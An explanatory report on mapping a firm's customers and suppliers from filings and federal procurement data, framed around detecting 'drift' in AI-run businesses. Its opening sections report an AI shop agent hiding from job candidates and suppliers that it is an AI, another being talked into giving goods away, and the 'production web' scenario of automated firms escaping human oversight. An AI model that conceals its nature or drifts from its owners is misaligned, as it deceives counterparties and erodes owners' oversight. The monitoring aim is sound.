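# Mapping a firm's customers, suppliers and other business partners from outside

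## Counterparty networks and the question of drift

A firm's counterparties are the parties it buys from, sells to, lends to, borrows from or pays. A counterparty network is a map of those dealings. Each firm is a node, and the dealings between two firms form a link with a direction and, if known, a value. Economists draw these maps for whole countries, usually calling them "production networks", to study, for example, how a shock at one company reaches others. Accountants, trade researchers and fraud investigators draw smaller ones around a single company.

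Some companies now let AI systems do most of their buying, selling and paying. Counterparty maps might help outsiders judge whether such a company still does what the humans responsible for it want, because outsiders cannot read its internal records but can see some of its counterparties. Nearly all the evidence on counterparty networks comes from firms run by people, so applying it to companies run by AI is an extrapolation.

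### Nodes, links and degree

A small American company that assembles bicycles might, in one year, buy frames for $400,000 from a factory in Taiwan, tires for $150,000 from a rubber company and bookkeeping for $50,000 from a local accountant. It might sell $700,000 worth of bicycles to a chain of shops and $200,000 worth to a city that runs a rental scheme. This network has six nodes (the city counts, although it is not a firm) and five links.

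The arrow linking two firms can follow the goods, from supplier to customer, or the money, from customer to supplier. If the arrows follow the goods, three point to the bicycle company and two point away from it. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) generates an artificial network by algorithm, with arrows that follow the goods in its results but the money in its stored data. A reader who misses the switch will mistake every supplier for a customer.

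A firm's degree is its number of partners. Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues (2023), in *Firm-level production networks*, call the number of suppliers the in-degree and the number of customers the out-degree, so the bicycle company has an in-degree of 3 and an out-degree of 2. Every link has exactly one seller and one buyer, so the average in-degree and the average out-degree are equal across a whole network. Both are the number of links divided by the number of nodes, here 5/6. But Bacilieri and colleagues found that very large firms can have a very high number of customers and far fewer suppliers, probably because a growing firm finds new buyers and meets its extra needs by ordering more from its existing suppliers.

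The value of a link is the money that passes along it in a given period. Without values, the accountant looks as important to the bicycle company as the frame factory, which takes two-thirds of its spending. Most datasets that outsiders can buy record only whether each pair of firms is linked.

Fujiwara and Aoyama (2008) mapped about a million firms in *Large-scale structure of a nation-wide production network* and pointed out that suppliers usually let their customers pay later, so each supply link also joins a creditor to a debtor. A factory that sells frames to a bicycle company on credit therefore has its own reasons to keep good records about the company and to worry about its financial health.

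### Why outsiders read other parties' records

A firm's website, press releases and annual report are risky to rely on because the firm writes them itself. One example is Andon Labs, a startup that has put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported co-founder Lukas Petersson's claim that the businesses run without a single human decision-maker. Luna, the AI agent that manages the shop, gives a slightly different account in *On Running a Real Business*. It says that no human approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards beforehand, but that it takes "strategic uncertainties" to what it calls the Board. Luna was answering someone online who had asked for logs separating the human decisions from the AI ones, but its post gives a description and no logs. Both accounts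 come from inside the organization, and outsiders can't check either of them.

The seafood supplier, though, has an invoice. Business dealings leave records with the other party, and sometimes with carriers and governments too. In the bicycle example, the frames cross the Pacific by ship, and the United States requires all seaborne trade to have a bill of lading, which names the shipper, the receiver and the goods. The city may publish its purchase in a contract database. If the rubber company trades on a US stock exchange, it must report any customer that brings in 10 percent or more of its revenue, but a customer buying $150,000 of tires is unlikely to reach that threshold. The chain of shops and the accountant are private and publish nothing, so an outsider might find two of the five links.

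Those two records are useful because the bicycle company did not write them alone. It needs the other party's silence to keep a dealing out of such records, and an accomplice or a fake partner to invent one. Firms have done both, but it takes more effort than wording a press release.

The outsiders are investors who doubt a company's reported sales, journalists, academic researchers, and regulators who have no power to inspect premises or demand the books. They cannot see the company's ledger, bank statements, contracts or internal messages. In an AI-run company, they also cannot see the system's logs or instructions, so they cannot tell who or what approved a purchase.

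Tax offices are much better placed to map these links. Bacilieri and colleagues list eleven countries and one Indian state where researchers have used transaction records collected for value-added tax. Elsewhere the links come from payment systems, as in Brazil, or from credit-rating companies, as in Japan. The Japanese raters ask each firm to name up to 24 or 60 suppliers and customers, which artificially caps its degree. For the United States, Bacilieri and colleagues list only commercial datasets that draw on company filings, shipping documents and credit reports.

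In Ecuador and Hungary, where the tax records are complete, firms have around 40 suppliers on average. In the incomplete datasets that Bacilieri and colleagues examined, the average is below 10. One of these, the commercial dataset FactSet, mainly covers large listed companies, which ought to have more suppliers than the average firm, so it is probably missing even more suppliers than these averages show.

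Incomplete records can also make a firm's network appear to change when it hasn't. Until 2018, Hungarian firms had to report only transactions above roughly $10,000. The tax authority then cut the threshold to about a tenth of that and removed it in 2020. The number of recorded transactions rose dramatically, and an analyst could mistake this effect of the reporting rules for a burst of new business relationships.

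### Drift and AI-run entities

An organization drifts when its conduct moves away from what its accountable humans directed or would approve. In a Delaware corporation, those humans are primarily the directors, since the board directs the company's affairs. In a small business, they may be a single owner.

The definition needs its second half, "or would approve", because instructions to an AI system tend to be short. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Andon Labs told Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, to make a profit, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself. Nobody told Mona which bakery to use, so an account with any reasonable bakery is acceptable. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, which nobody had prohibited. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison,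 2026) repeats Andon Labs' account of 120 eggs being delivered to the café, which has no stove.

An Andon Labs employee attributed purchases like the gloves to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When old orders fall outside it, Mona no longer has any record of them. One bad order is a mistake, but if the purchases kept moving further from anything the owners would accept, that would be drift. This would be true even if forgetfulness were the whole cause, because the definition does not require the AI system to want anything.

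Drift can also happen without changing the list of partners. Anthropic, the AI company, let an agent called Claudius run a small shop in its office, and customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. The customers were the same people as before, and only the value of their links to the shop had changed. A map that records just whether each pair is linked would have missed this.

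An AI-run entity is an organization or account whose routine decisions to buy, sell or pay are made mostly by AI systems. Many firms use AI without meeting this definition. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "AI-augmented" companies, where software improves a retailer's performance but people still set merchandising strategy and pricing rules, from "autonomous business models", where algorithms become the main agents that carry out and adapt the business. A company can move from one to the other with no clear date for the change. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, describes Skyfall AI, a startup that plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, with people withdrawing gradually. Such a purchase would at least let observers compare the firm's partners before and after.

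An AI-run entity may look like any other company from the outside. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes placing an AI-directed unit inside an ordinary European limited company. The company would be the legal person, while entities controlled by humans would remain liable. Even trading partners may not know that they are dealing with an AI. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Luna did not disclose at the start of job interviews that it was an AI, admitted it only when pressed, and behaved the same way with suppliers.

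The definition is harder to apply to a company with no accountable humans left. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes how a person could create one under US law by forming a limited liability company, signing an operating agreement that binds it to do whatever an autonomous tool specifies, and then withdrawing as its last member. It is unclear what such a company's conduct could drift from, except perhaps the founder's original agreement.

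The AI-run businesses known today are tiny. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, November 2026) reported that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model match or exceed the takings. A business of that size leaves almost no trace in filings or shipping records.

The larger worry about drift, and the reason to connect it with trading partners, comes from a thought experiment called the "production web". It appeared in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, breaks it into steps. Competition pushes companies to automate their internal work to move faster, and to prefer trading with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. Eventually the automated companies supply one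 another in a closed loop, and neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to look after people. By then even their boards cannot tell whose interests the companies serve. If anything like this happened, the shift toward automated partners would be part of the mechanism, and outsiders with a good enough map of those partners could in principle observe it. No data support the scenario yet.

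### What can look like drift

Suppose the bicycle company has handed its purchasing to an AI system, and a year later the Taiwanese factory has disappeared from the company's import records. The frames now come from a trading company in Hong Kong, so the map has lost one link and gained another.

The most mundane explanation is ordinary business change. The factory may have closed or raised its prices, and firms routinely replace suppliers. The number of partners is little help in spotting unusual cases. Bacilieri and colleagues found that larger firms tend to have more partners, but that firms of the same size can have very many or very few.

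The managers may have approved the change, or the rule that led to it. They may have told the purchasing system to take the fastest reliable quote, and the trading company, itself automated, answers within seconds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), in its retelling of the production web, describes automated companies clustering together because they can deal with each other at machine speed. A company whose AI served its owners faithfully would often make the same choice, so a growing share of automated partners is weak evidence of drift on its own. The test is whether the humans would still approve if they saw the results, and a board that has given up regular reviews to keep pace with competitors may not have considered this.

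People may also have arranged the switch dishonestly. If the owner secretly holds the trading company and uses it to skim money, the switch is fraud directed by the accountable human, and replacing the AI system would leave the culprit in place. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a human directed the switch or the AI system made it on its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with AI agents. It notes that the agents could do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them, but that holding the founder liable would be difficult. A founder who did give the order would therefore have a motive to blame the software.

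The remaining possibility is drift, meaning that the purchasing system settled on the trading company for reasons that nobody set and the owner would reject. An owner has a strong incentive to stop this, but has to notice it first. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the point about incentives for companies through which AIs would act, arguing that a human owner will not be inclined to let the company's assets serve an AI's private goals.

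All four histories produce the same two changes on the map. The map shows dealings and not intentions, so an outsider who wants to choose between the histories needs other evidence, such as who owns the trading company, what it charges, and whether similar firms made the same move that year.

### The order of work

The analyst first collects the records: company filings, government contract databases and import manifests. The next steps are to decide which names in them refer to the same company (entity resolution) and to estimate the links and values that no record contains (network reconstruction). The analyst then learns what is normal, above all the turnover, meaning the share of trading relationships that begin or end in a period. It makes sense only after that to test for particular shifts: a new intermediary between the firm and its old partners, money that returns to where it started,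 a partner that does not exist or is not independent, or a move toward other AI-run entities. The last step is to judge whether any of this amounts to drift. The order matters because errors in early steps affect later ones. If the Taiwanese factory appears under two spellings and the analyst fails to join them, the bicycle company will appear to have an extra supplier, and a later test for new partners will wrongly count it as one.

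## Finding customers and suppliers in company filings

Listed companies have to publish reports, and some of these mention business partners. In the United States, the most useful is the annual report on Form 10-K, which listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. It rarely lists all of a company's customers or suppliers. The company has to report only its major customers, those that account for at least 10 percent of its revenue.

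### The 10 percent rule

The threshold comes from segment reporting, the accounting rules that require a company to break down its results by line of business. The US standard was issued in 1997 as SFAS 131 and is now ASC 280. If a single outside customer provides 10 percent or more of revenue, the company must disclose that fact, the amount of revenue from each such customer, and the segments that earned it. It does not have to name the customer. Companies that the reporting firm knows to be under common control count as one customer, and so does the whole US federal government. IFRS 8, the international counterpart, uses the same threshold and also lets the company leave out the name, but it requires the company to judge whether various state-controlled bodies count as one customer.

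If the bicycle company from the previous section had listed its shares, the chain of shops (78 percent of its sales) and the city (22 percent) would both appear in its segment note, perhaps as "Customer A" and "Customer B". The frame factory would not appear, because neither standard has an equivalent rule for suppliers. An outsider can find a supplier through the customer rule only if the supplier is listed and reports the company as a major customer.

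Suppliers' filings help most when the buyer is very large. *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* (Cohen and Frazzini, 2008) examined the listed customers that US companies had reported over 25 years. The average customer was bigger than about 90 percent of listed US companies, while the average supplier was near the middle. Suppliers' filings will seldom help with a buyer as small as the bicycle company.

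### What happened to the names

The duty to name customers came from Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, as Akamah explains in *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity*. Cohen and Frazzini mistakenly attribute it to SFAS 131. Item 101 of the regulation covers the description of the business. Its old wording addressed dependence on "a single customer, or a few customers" and the naming of those customers, as a comparison of the old and new versions by the law firm Akin Gump shows. A company had to name a customer if that customer accounted for at least 10 percent of consolidated sales and losing it would do the company material harm. A company could therefore leave a 12 percent customer unnamed if its managers judged that the loss would not be materially harmful.

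The SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S–K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), in force since November 9 of that year, removed the sentence about names. It also replaced a list of twelve required topics with a shorter list of examples, which a company covers only where they are material to understanding its business. One example is dependence on key customers, "including governmental customers". The SEC said such dependence would generally be material to an investment decision, so a company that depends on one buyer should still disclose this, but it can now mostly choose whether to name the buyer.

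Smaller companies can follow a separate version of Item 101 if their shares held by outside investors are worth less than $250 million, or if they meet a second test based on revenue. The current text, in the SEC's *Subpart 229.100*, requires them to include the "names of principal suppliers" where material, along with any dependence on a few major customers. This is the only part of Item 101 that still requires partners' names, and it covers suppliers, which are harder to find than customers.

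Item 101 has not changed since 2020, but the SEC is reconsidering much of what surrounds it:

- In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, announced a review of all of Regulation S-K. He argued that it often produces information that may not matter to a reasonable investor, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Announces Comprehensive Review of Regulation S-K* (2026).
- A proposal from May 2026 would make lighter disclosure the default for about 81 percent of the domestic companies the SEC analyzed, as the law professor Georgiev (2026) pointed out in a letter opposing it in its current form. The effect on customer and supplier names would depend on which version of Item 101 those companies then followed.
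- In November 2026 the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) proposed amending the rules on related persons and on exhibits, which are two other places to look for partners. It would leave Item 101 alone. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) stresses that existing requirements remain in effect for now.

### Companies that withhold names

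Even under the old rule, companies often acknowledged a major customer without naming it. Akamah studied 3,866 US companies from 1999 to 2013 and found that they withheld the name in 42 percent of cases on average. In an earlier study that Akamah cites, Ellis, Fee and Thomas found that companies withheld the names of 28 percent of major customers between 1976 and 2006. The two samples cover different companies and years, so the gap doesn't show that secrecy was rising. Ellis, Fee and Thomas also searched news archives and SEC filings for 188 of the hidden customers and identified ten.

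The legitimate reason for companies to keep customers' names secret is that a rival that learns who a company's best customer is can try to win it over. A privately held rival does not have to disclose similar information. Akamah found that companies withheld more names in industries with a larger share of private firms, which fits this explanation.

This pattern also fits a less respectable explanation, that managers use competition as an excuse to hide a bad deal. A dominant customer can force a dependent supplier to cut its prices, and naming that customer would help shareholders see why profits are poor and likely to stay poor. To separate the motives, Akamah took companies that made at least 20 percent of their sales to major customers and compared those in the most profitable quarter of their industry with those in the least profitable quarter. The connection between private rivals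 and secrecy was stronger in both groups than among other companies. Since the unprofitable companies had little to protect from competitors, unlike the profitable ones, Akamah concludes that they were hiding bad news.

This comparison alone is not conclusive, because both groups behaved the same way and Akamah inferred a different motive for each. But in Akamah's further tests, the pattern among the unprofitable companies was stronger where managers scored low on a measure of ability, and where the supplier was in financial distress or easy to replace. Protecting a trade secret would not obviously produce those differences.

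Akamah also found a way to identify some unnamed customers later. A company that goes bankrupt has to list its major unsecured creditors, including suppliers it has not paid. Akamah took suppliers from these lists and checked whether their earlier filings had named the bankrupt company as a customer. When the customer first announced its troubles, its share price moved more closely with those of suppliers that had named it than with those of suppliers that had kept it anonymous. Investors evidently had trouble working out the links that suppliers had not disclosed.

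Most of this evidence predates the 2020 change, and all of it concerns companies run by people. A listed company has the same reporting duties whether people or AIs do its buying and selling, so reading filings also works for AI-run companies, though the motives for secrecy may differ. In either case, an unnamed customer is too common to be a warning sign by itself.

### China's top five

China's securities regulator bases its disclosure rule for customers and suppliers on a ranking, rather than a threshold as in the United States. The Chinese standard for annual reports, as revised in 2021, requires a listed company to disclose the combined share of sales that goes to its five largest customers and the combined share of purchases that comes from its five largest suppliers. It must also disclose how much of each involves related parties, such as firms under the same owner. The regulator encourages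 companies to name these customers and suppliers and give individual amounts, but does not require this.

The ranking covers suppliers, and it applies even when the largest partners are small. Its weakness is that it combines the partners' shares into one figure. The bicycle company has three suppliers, so its top-five share of purchases would be 100 percent. The figure would stay the same if a trading company in Hong Kong replaced the Taiwanese frame factory, and an outsider would not see the change unless the bicycle company voluntarily named its suppliers.

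### Building the list

An analyst starts with the company's own 10-K. Major customers can appear in the description of the business, the risk factors, the segment note, or a separate note on "concentrations", and one of these may give a customer's name while another gives its percentage of revenue. The analyst also records unnamed customers with their share of revenue, because a customer identified only as 23 percent of revenue may have been named in an earlier year's filing.

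The next step is to search other companies' filings for the company's name, which reveals most supplier links. The SEC's free full-text search covers filings since 2001. A match may concern a lawsuit or a competitor, so a person or program has to read the sentence around it.

Contracts and related-party notes add links that the 10 percent rule misses. A US company must attach to its filings any contract on which its business substantially depends, which can include a supply contract. It may black out immaterial terms that it treats as confidential. It must also describe transactions above $120,000 in which its directors, executives, large shareholders or their close relatives have a material interest. These disclosures depend on the company's honesty, and in fraud cases the company has often left out the related party that matters.

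Every link needs a record of the period it covers, the date the filing became public, and the page it came from. A 10-K for 2025 may appear as late as the end of March 2026, so a customer gained in January 2025 could remain undisclosed for almost fifteen months. Cohen and Frazzini allowed for this delay by waiting six months after the end of a supplier's financial year before treating a link as public knowledge. An AI purchasing system could change suppliers several times in that period, and the annual reports might show only the last of them, or none.

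### When a link disappears from the filings

A major customer can disappear from a growing supplier's filings even if it keeps buying the same amount every year, such as $12 million of parts.

| Year | Supplier's revenue | Sales to the customer | Share of revenue | Must the supplier report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $12 million | 12.0% | Yes |
| 2 | $110 million | $12 million | 10.9% | Yes |
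| 3 | $120 million | $12 million | 10.0% | Yes |
| 4 | $130 million | $12 million | 9.2% | No |

In year 4, a map built from filings loses a link even though the relationship continues. If the supplier's revenue fell back to $100 million, the link would return and look like a new relationship.

The analyst can catch many of these cases by comparing the last amount reported with the new threshold. In year 4 the threshold is 10 percent of $130 million, or $13 million. The customer's last reported purchases were $12 million, so its disappearance isn't evidence that it bought less. If its last reported purchases had been $40 million, its disappearance would mean that they had fallen by more than $27 million, provided the supplier was following the rule. The analyst should first check whether the customer still appears in the segment note without its name. Some companies also print a mark for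 "less than 10 percent" beside a former major customer, which confirms that its purchases were below the threshold.

The same effect distorts measurements across many firms. Links in Cohen and Frazzini's data lasted 2.7 years on average, with a median of two. These figures measure how long customers stayed in the filings, and many of the relationships must have lasted longer.

### What commercial databases add

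Instead of reading thousands of filings themselves, most researchers start from Compustat, a database of company accounts owned by S&P Global, whose segment files include the customers that companies report. These customers can still be hard to identify. Before 1998, most appeared under abbreviations that could vary between suppliers and from year to year. Cohen and Frazzini used a program that matches words by sound to suggest candidates, then chose between them by hand and dropped any customer without a unique match. Akamah had to sort 32,734 different customer labels into those that named a customer and those that did not. Even when a customer is named, the dollar amount of sales to it may be missing, as it was in about 19 percent of the yearly observations in Cohen and Frazzini's matched data.

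FactSet and Bloomberg sell broader maps that also draw on press releases, investor presentations and company websites. They record each relationship for both companies, so when a supplier names a customer, the supplier is added to that customer's list. This saves the reverse search and picks up partners below the 10 percent threshold. But companies choose what to put in a press release, and they tend to name famous customers rather than obscure ones. Bloomberg also estimates the value of some relationships that no company has disclosed. An analyst should keep these estimates separate from reported amounts, and find out when a database treats a relationship as over. If a vendor ends a relationship whenever the latest filing doesn't mention it, the $12 million customer will disappear from the database too.

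Some suppliers report to credit-reporting agencies how promptly their customers pay, but these records also cover only a small share of suppliers. Akamah notes that of more than 500,000 suppliers that extend credit, only about 10,000 report to Experian, one of the largest agencies.

### Whether the reported links carry information

Cohen and Frazzini used share prices to test whether the links that do appear in filings matter much, given the many gaps. Their data covered 11,484 supplier-customer pairs of US-listed companies between 1980 and 2004. The average customer accounted for 19.8 percent of its supplier's sales, and the median customer for just under 15 percent.

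One pair was Coastcast, which made golf club heads, and the golf company Callaway, which accounted for half of Coastcast's sales in 2001. In June of that year Callaway warned that its earnings would fall short, and its shares lost 30 percent in two days. Coastcast's shares did not react, and analysts left their forecasts for the company unchanged. Coastcast announced a loss in July, and its share price had adjusted by about two months after Callaway's warning. Investors could have anticipated this from Coastcast's filings.

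To find out whether this happened regularly, Cohen and Frazzini simulated a trading strategy using data from 1981 to 2004. Each month, they ranked suppliers by how their customers' shares had performed the month before and divided the suppliers into five groups. They then simulated buying shares in the group with the best-performing customers and selling short the group with the worst, betting that those prices would fall, and holding both positions for a month. If investors had taken the links into account immediately, customers' past returns would not have helped predict suppliers' returns.

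The portfolio gained 1.58 percent a month. Part of this gain could be a reward for known risks, so Cohen and Frazzini regressed the monthly returns on standard market factors and took the intercept, called alpha, as the unexplained part. Alpha was 1.56 percent a month with factors for the overall market, company size and the ratio of book value to market value. It was 1.24 percent after they added momentum (the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well) and liquidity. On average, about 60 percent of a supplier's eventual price move happened in the same month as the customer's price move, and the rest over the next six months.

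Cohen and Frazzini blame investors' inattention, and they have decent evidence. Among large companies, the portfolio earned 2.70 percent a month where few of the mutual funds holding the supplier also held the customer. Where many funds held both, and so had reason to follow both companies, it earned 0.61 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

Cohen and Frazzini also compared the same pairs of companies in years when the supplier reported the customer and years when it did not. In the reported years, the correlation between the two companies' operating incomes was 39 percent higher, and the correlation between their sales was 51 percent higher. A jump or fall in the customer's share price predicted the supplier's later profits only when the link was in the filings. Some of the unreported years must have included continuing sales below the reporting threshold, so the real difference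 between trading and not trading may be larger.

The trading profit has looked less reliable over time. Cohen and Frazzini's figures fall from 1.96 percent a month in 1981–1992 to 1.27 percent in 1993–2004. With every company weighted equally, the later figure is 0.70 percent and no longer statistically significant. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 published predictors of share returns and found that the returns from trading on them were on average 58 percent lower after publication. Ali and Hirshleifer (2020), in *Shared Analyst Coverage*, linked companies that the same analysts follow. After they controlled for momentum across those links, the customer effect produced no significant alpha. This suggests that customer links are one case of a wider pattern in which news spreads slowly between related companies.

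The links are no less real if trading on them stops being profitable. If investors now read filings more carefully, or buy a database compiled from them, a supplier's share price will react on the day of its customer's bad news, leaving no profit for anyone who trades a month later, but the supplier will still have lost the sales. The tests cover less than the maps people build from the same data. They include only pairs in which both companies are listed and the customer is large, so they provide no evidence about the private suppliers and small customers that filings leave out.

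## Finding government buyers and subcontractors in procurement databases

The 10 percent rule treats the whole US federal government as one customer. Federal procurement databases split it into agencies and offices, and they cover private companies as well as listed ones. Agencies reported about $755 billion in contract commitments for the 2024 financial year, according to *Federal Spending Transparency* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

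The government writes these records itself. The databases also hold reports on subcontractors, which can reveal a company's suppliers, but the company writes those.

### How an award becomes public

A company that wants a federal contract registers on SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, where it receives a unique entity identifier and declares any parent company. When an agency signs a contract, its contracting office enters the details in its own software, which passes them to a central database. For decades that database was the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), and many guides still use that name.

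The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs both systems, has been moving FPDS into SAM.gov in stages. It closed the main FPDS search page on February 24, 2026, and GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) describes SAM.gov as the only authoritative place to search for contracts from that date. Anyone can open an account and search there, but *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* directs users elsewhere for NASA's awards. According to *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov*, the old bulk-data feed was due to close by the end of September 2026, so new projects should use its replacement. The Treasury's USAspending.gov republishes much of the contract data alongside data on grants and loans.

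Agencies must report unclassified purchases above the "micro-purchase" threshold, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025 (Department of Energy, 2025). A yearly sale of $12,000 may therefore no longer appear in the records.

### One award, field by field

In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a cloud-computing contract called JEDI. Poulson (2020) printed a shortened version of the contract's record in *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

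| Field | Entry | Use in a counterparty map |
|---|---|---|
| Contract number | HQ003420D0001, modification 0 | Connects later changes and orders to this award |
| Agency | Washington Headquarters Services, for the Defense Department's chief information officer | Identifies the buyer, and the office it was buying for |
| Recipient | Microsoft Corporation | Identifies the seller |
| Parent | Microsoft Corporation | Shows that the seller declared no separate owner |
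| Date signed | October 25, 2019 | Dates the start of the link |
| Obligation | $0 | Gives the money committed so far |
| Potential value | $10 billion | Gives the ceiling |
| Competition | Full and open, seven offers | Shows whether the seller had rivals |

Full records also give the place of performance, which is where the work happens and may be far from the seller's offices.

A map that used JEDI's potential value would show the Pentagon as a new $10 billion customer of Microsoft before the Pentagon had committed any money. JEDI was an umbrella contract, under which agencies commit money through separate orders. Poulson found one order for $1 million, the minimum that the Pentagon had guaranteed the winner over two years. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021, so Microsoft never received most of the $10 billion.

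### Obligations, ceilings and payments

An obligation is a legal commitment to pay. The ceiling, or potential value, is what the contract would be worth if the agency used every option to extend it. The current value, which counts only the options the agency has already used, falls between the two. Payments, which the government calls outlays, come last.

Suppose the bicycle company wins a contract to supply the National Park Service for one year at $100,000, with options for two more years at the same price. The agency might file these records:

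| Date | Action | Change in obligation | Total obligation | Current value | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original award | +$60,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| September 2025 | Adds funds | +$40,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| March 2026 | Uses first option | +$100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| June 2026 | Cancels unspent funds | −$15,000 | $185,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

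To turn this into a dated link, the analyst adds up each year's changes, which come to $100,000 for 2025 and $85,000 for 2026. Mistakenly adding the totals would give $545,000. The Park Service may have paid only $150,000 by the end of June, because invoices arrive after the money is committed.

Records contain errors in all these amounts. Poulson found contracts with a ceiling of almost exactly $1 trillion and nothing obligated. To limit the effect of such errors, he ranked each agency's suppliers separately by obligation, current value and ceiling, and kept each company's best rank. IBM came 2nd, 3rd and 19th at Customs and Border Protection, so he ranked it 2nd. This method works well for comparing many suppliers, but it can hide a fall in one company's sales, so obligations are better for following a company over time.

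Agencies are also supposed to check their own data, but GAO found that only 36 of 70 completed the required quality reports for 2023, according to MeriTalk. The other 34 accounted for almost $2 billion in obligations, a tiny part of federal buying, so their failure is less serious than it first appears.

### Subcontractors

A subaward passes part of a federal award to another organization. A company with a federal contract must generally report its first-tier subcontractors, the ones it hires directly. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the threshold for these reports from $30,000 to $40,000 in October 2025. According to *Subaward Reporting in SAM.gov*, filing moved from a separate website to SAM.gov on March 8, 2025. Recipients of federal grants file similar reports.

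Each report gives the subcontractor's name, an amount and a date. Few other public records show whom a private company pays and how much. If the bicycle company hired a builder for $60,000 to install bicycle racks for the Park Service, the builder should appear. The frame factory probably would not, because the rules exclude long-term supply arrangements that serve several contracts. The builder's own suppliers would not appear either, because *4.1401 Applicability*, part of the federal purchasing rules, limits reporting to first-tier subcontractors.

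The largest audit of subaward reports, GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023), covers grants. It tested about 6 million records filed between 2010 and 2023, and counted a record as a likely duplicate if it matched another in six fields, including the award, recipient, amount and date. About 1.5 million records, or 25 percent, met this test, and they came from only about 280,000 original reports. Officials suggested that some recipients had refiled the same subaward because they thought they had to keep a running total, or had copied an old report and forgotten to delete it.

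Some reported subaward amounts were impossible. One subaward was listed as $1 quintillion, and another record repeated a 16-digit identification number as the dollar amount. In 25,260 records, the subaward was larger than the grant that funded it, which is occasionally legitimate but usually an error. The filing system had few checks for such errors, and GSA's policy was to publish whatever recipients submitted. More than 2.4 million reports were also late.

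GAO did not test subcontracts in this audit, but companies reported them through the same system, so similar errors are likely. An analyst can flag any subaward larger than its parent award and calculate the total with and without suspected duplicates, since a company may have made two identical payments on one day.

Missing reports are harder to correct than duplicates, because they remove a link from the data instead of inflating it. GAO estimated that about 70 percent of the larger awards in two small-business research programs had at least one subcontractor or consultant. *Federal Information Transparency* (Arkin 2026), testimony to a Senate committee, reports that only 10 percent of the awards GAO reviewed had any subaward information on USAspending.gov. The gap is large, though some of the missing subcontracts were probably too small to report.

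Enforcement has been weak too. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Small Business Subcontracting Requirements* (2022) reviewed 49 contracts with small businesses. On 34 of them, worth $497.9 million, the contractors had not met the reporting requirement and defense officials had not checked. The officials said they had not known about the requirement.

A subcontract report is fairly good evidence of a relationship, but a missing report is little evidence that there isn't one. In an AI-run company, the same system might choose the subcontractors and file the reports. An outsider would then have no independent record of its choices unless the subcontractor published one.

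### What is absent or late

Even for direct contracts, the databases have gaps that an analyst could mistake for a lack of business:

- Agencies keep classified contracts out of the public databases. Gonzalez, writing for Brown University's Watson Institute, cites an estimate of at least $28 billion in military and intelligence awards to Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company between 2018 and 2022, and argues that the true figure is probably much higher.
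- Defense contracts reach the public database 90 days late, as Poulson notes. The Pentagon separately announces awards above $9 million, a threshold that rose from $7.5 million in October 2025 according to Redstone GCI's *DFARS Final Rule Updates Acquisition-Related Thresholds for Inflation*, so a large new customer can be visible sooner.
- Agencies sometimes use "other transaction agreements", flexible deals that are exempt from certain purchasing laws. Arkin identified $77.5 billion of these that the Defense Department had reported on SAM.gov for 2021 to 2025 but not on USAspending.gov. An analyst has to search both sites.
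- Some agencies do not report to USAspending.gov at all. GAO counted 49 of 152 for 2022, although many of them may have no duty to.

The fields for a product's origin can also leave out its suppliers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that FPDS listed the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 F-35 fighter jet contracts. This describes the finished aircraft, and the database had no information on the companies that supplied parts and raw materials to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

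### When the maker is missing

The software company VMware advertised that every federal agency was its customer, but in 2023 it signed only one public contract, worth $228,760, with the Air Force. Tau explained the discrepancy in *Billions In Taxpayer Dollars Set Aside For Small Businesses* by analyzing procurement records and filing more than 50 Freedom of Information Act requests for contracts.

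V3Gate, one of VMware's resellers, won a contract worth up to $81 million from the Department of Veterans Affairs for VMware licenses, support and services. The contract showed that V3Gate sold points, which the department could exchange for training and support from VMware's own staff. V3Gate mainly handled the billing and managed the points. The award data shows money going from the department to V3Gate and does not list VMware as a party.

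None of this was secret or illegal. Federal agencies have a target of giving 23 percent of their contract spending to small businesses, and buying a large company's software through a small reseller helps them reach it. Defenders of the practice compare resellers to supermarkets, which also sell other companies' goods. The example shows that an intermediary can appear in a company's network because of a customer's targets, even if the company's own aims haven't changed.

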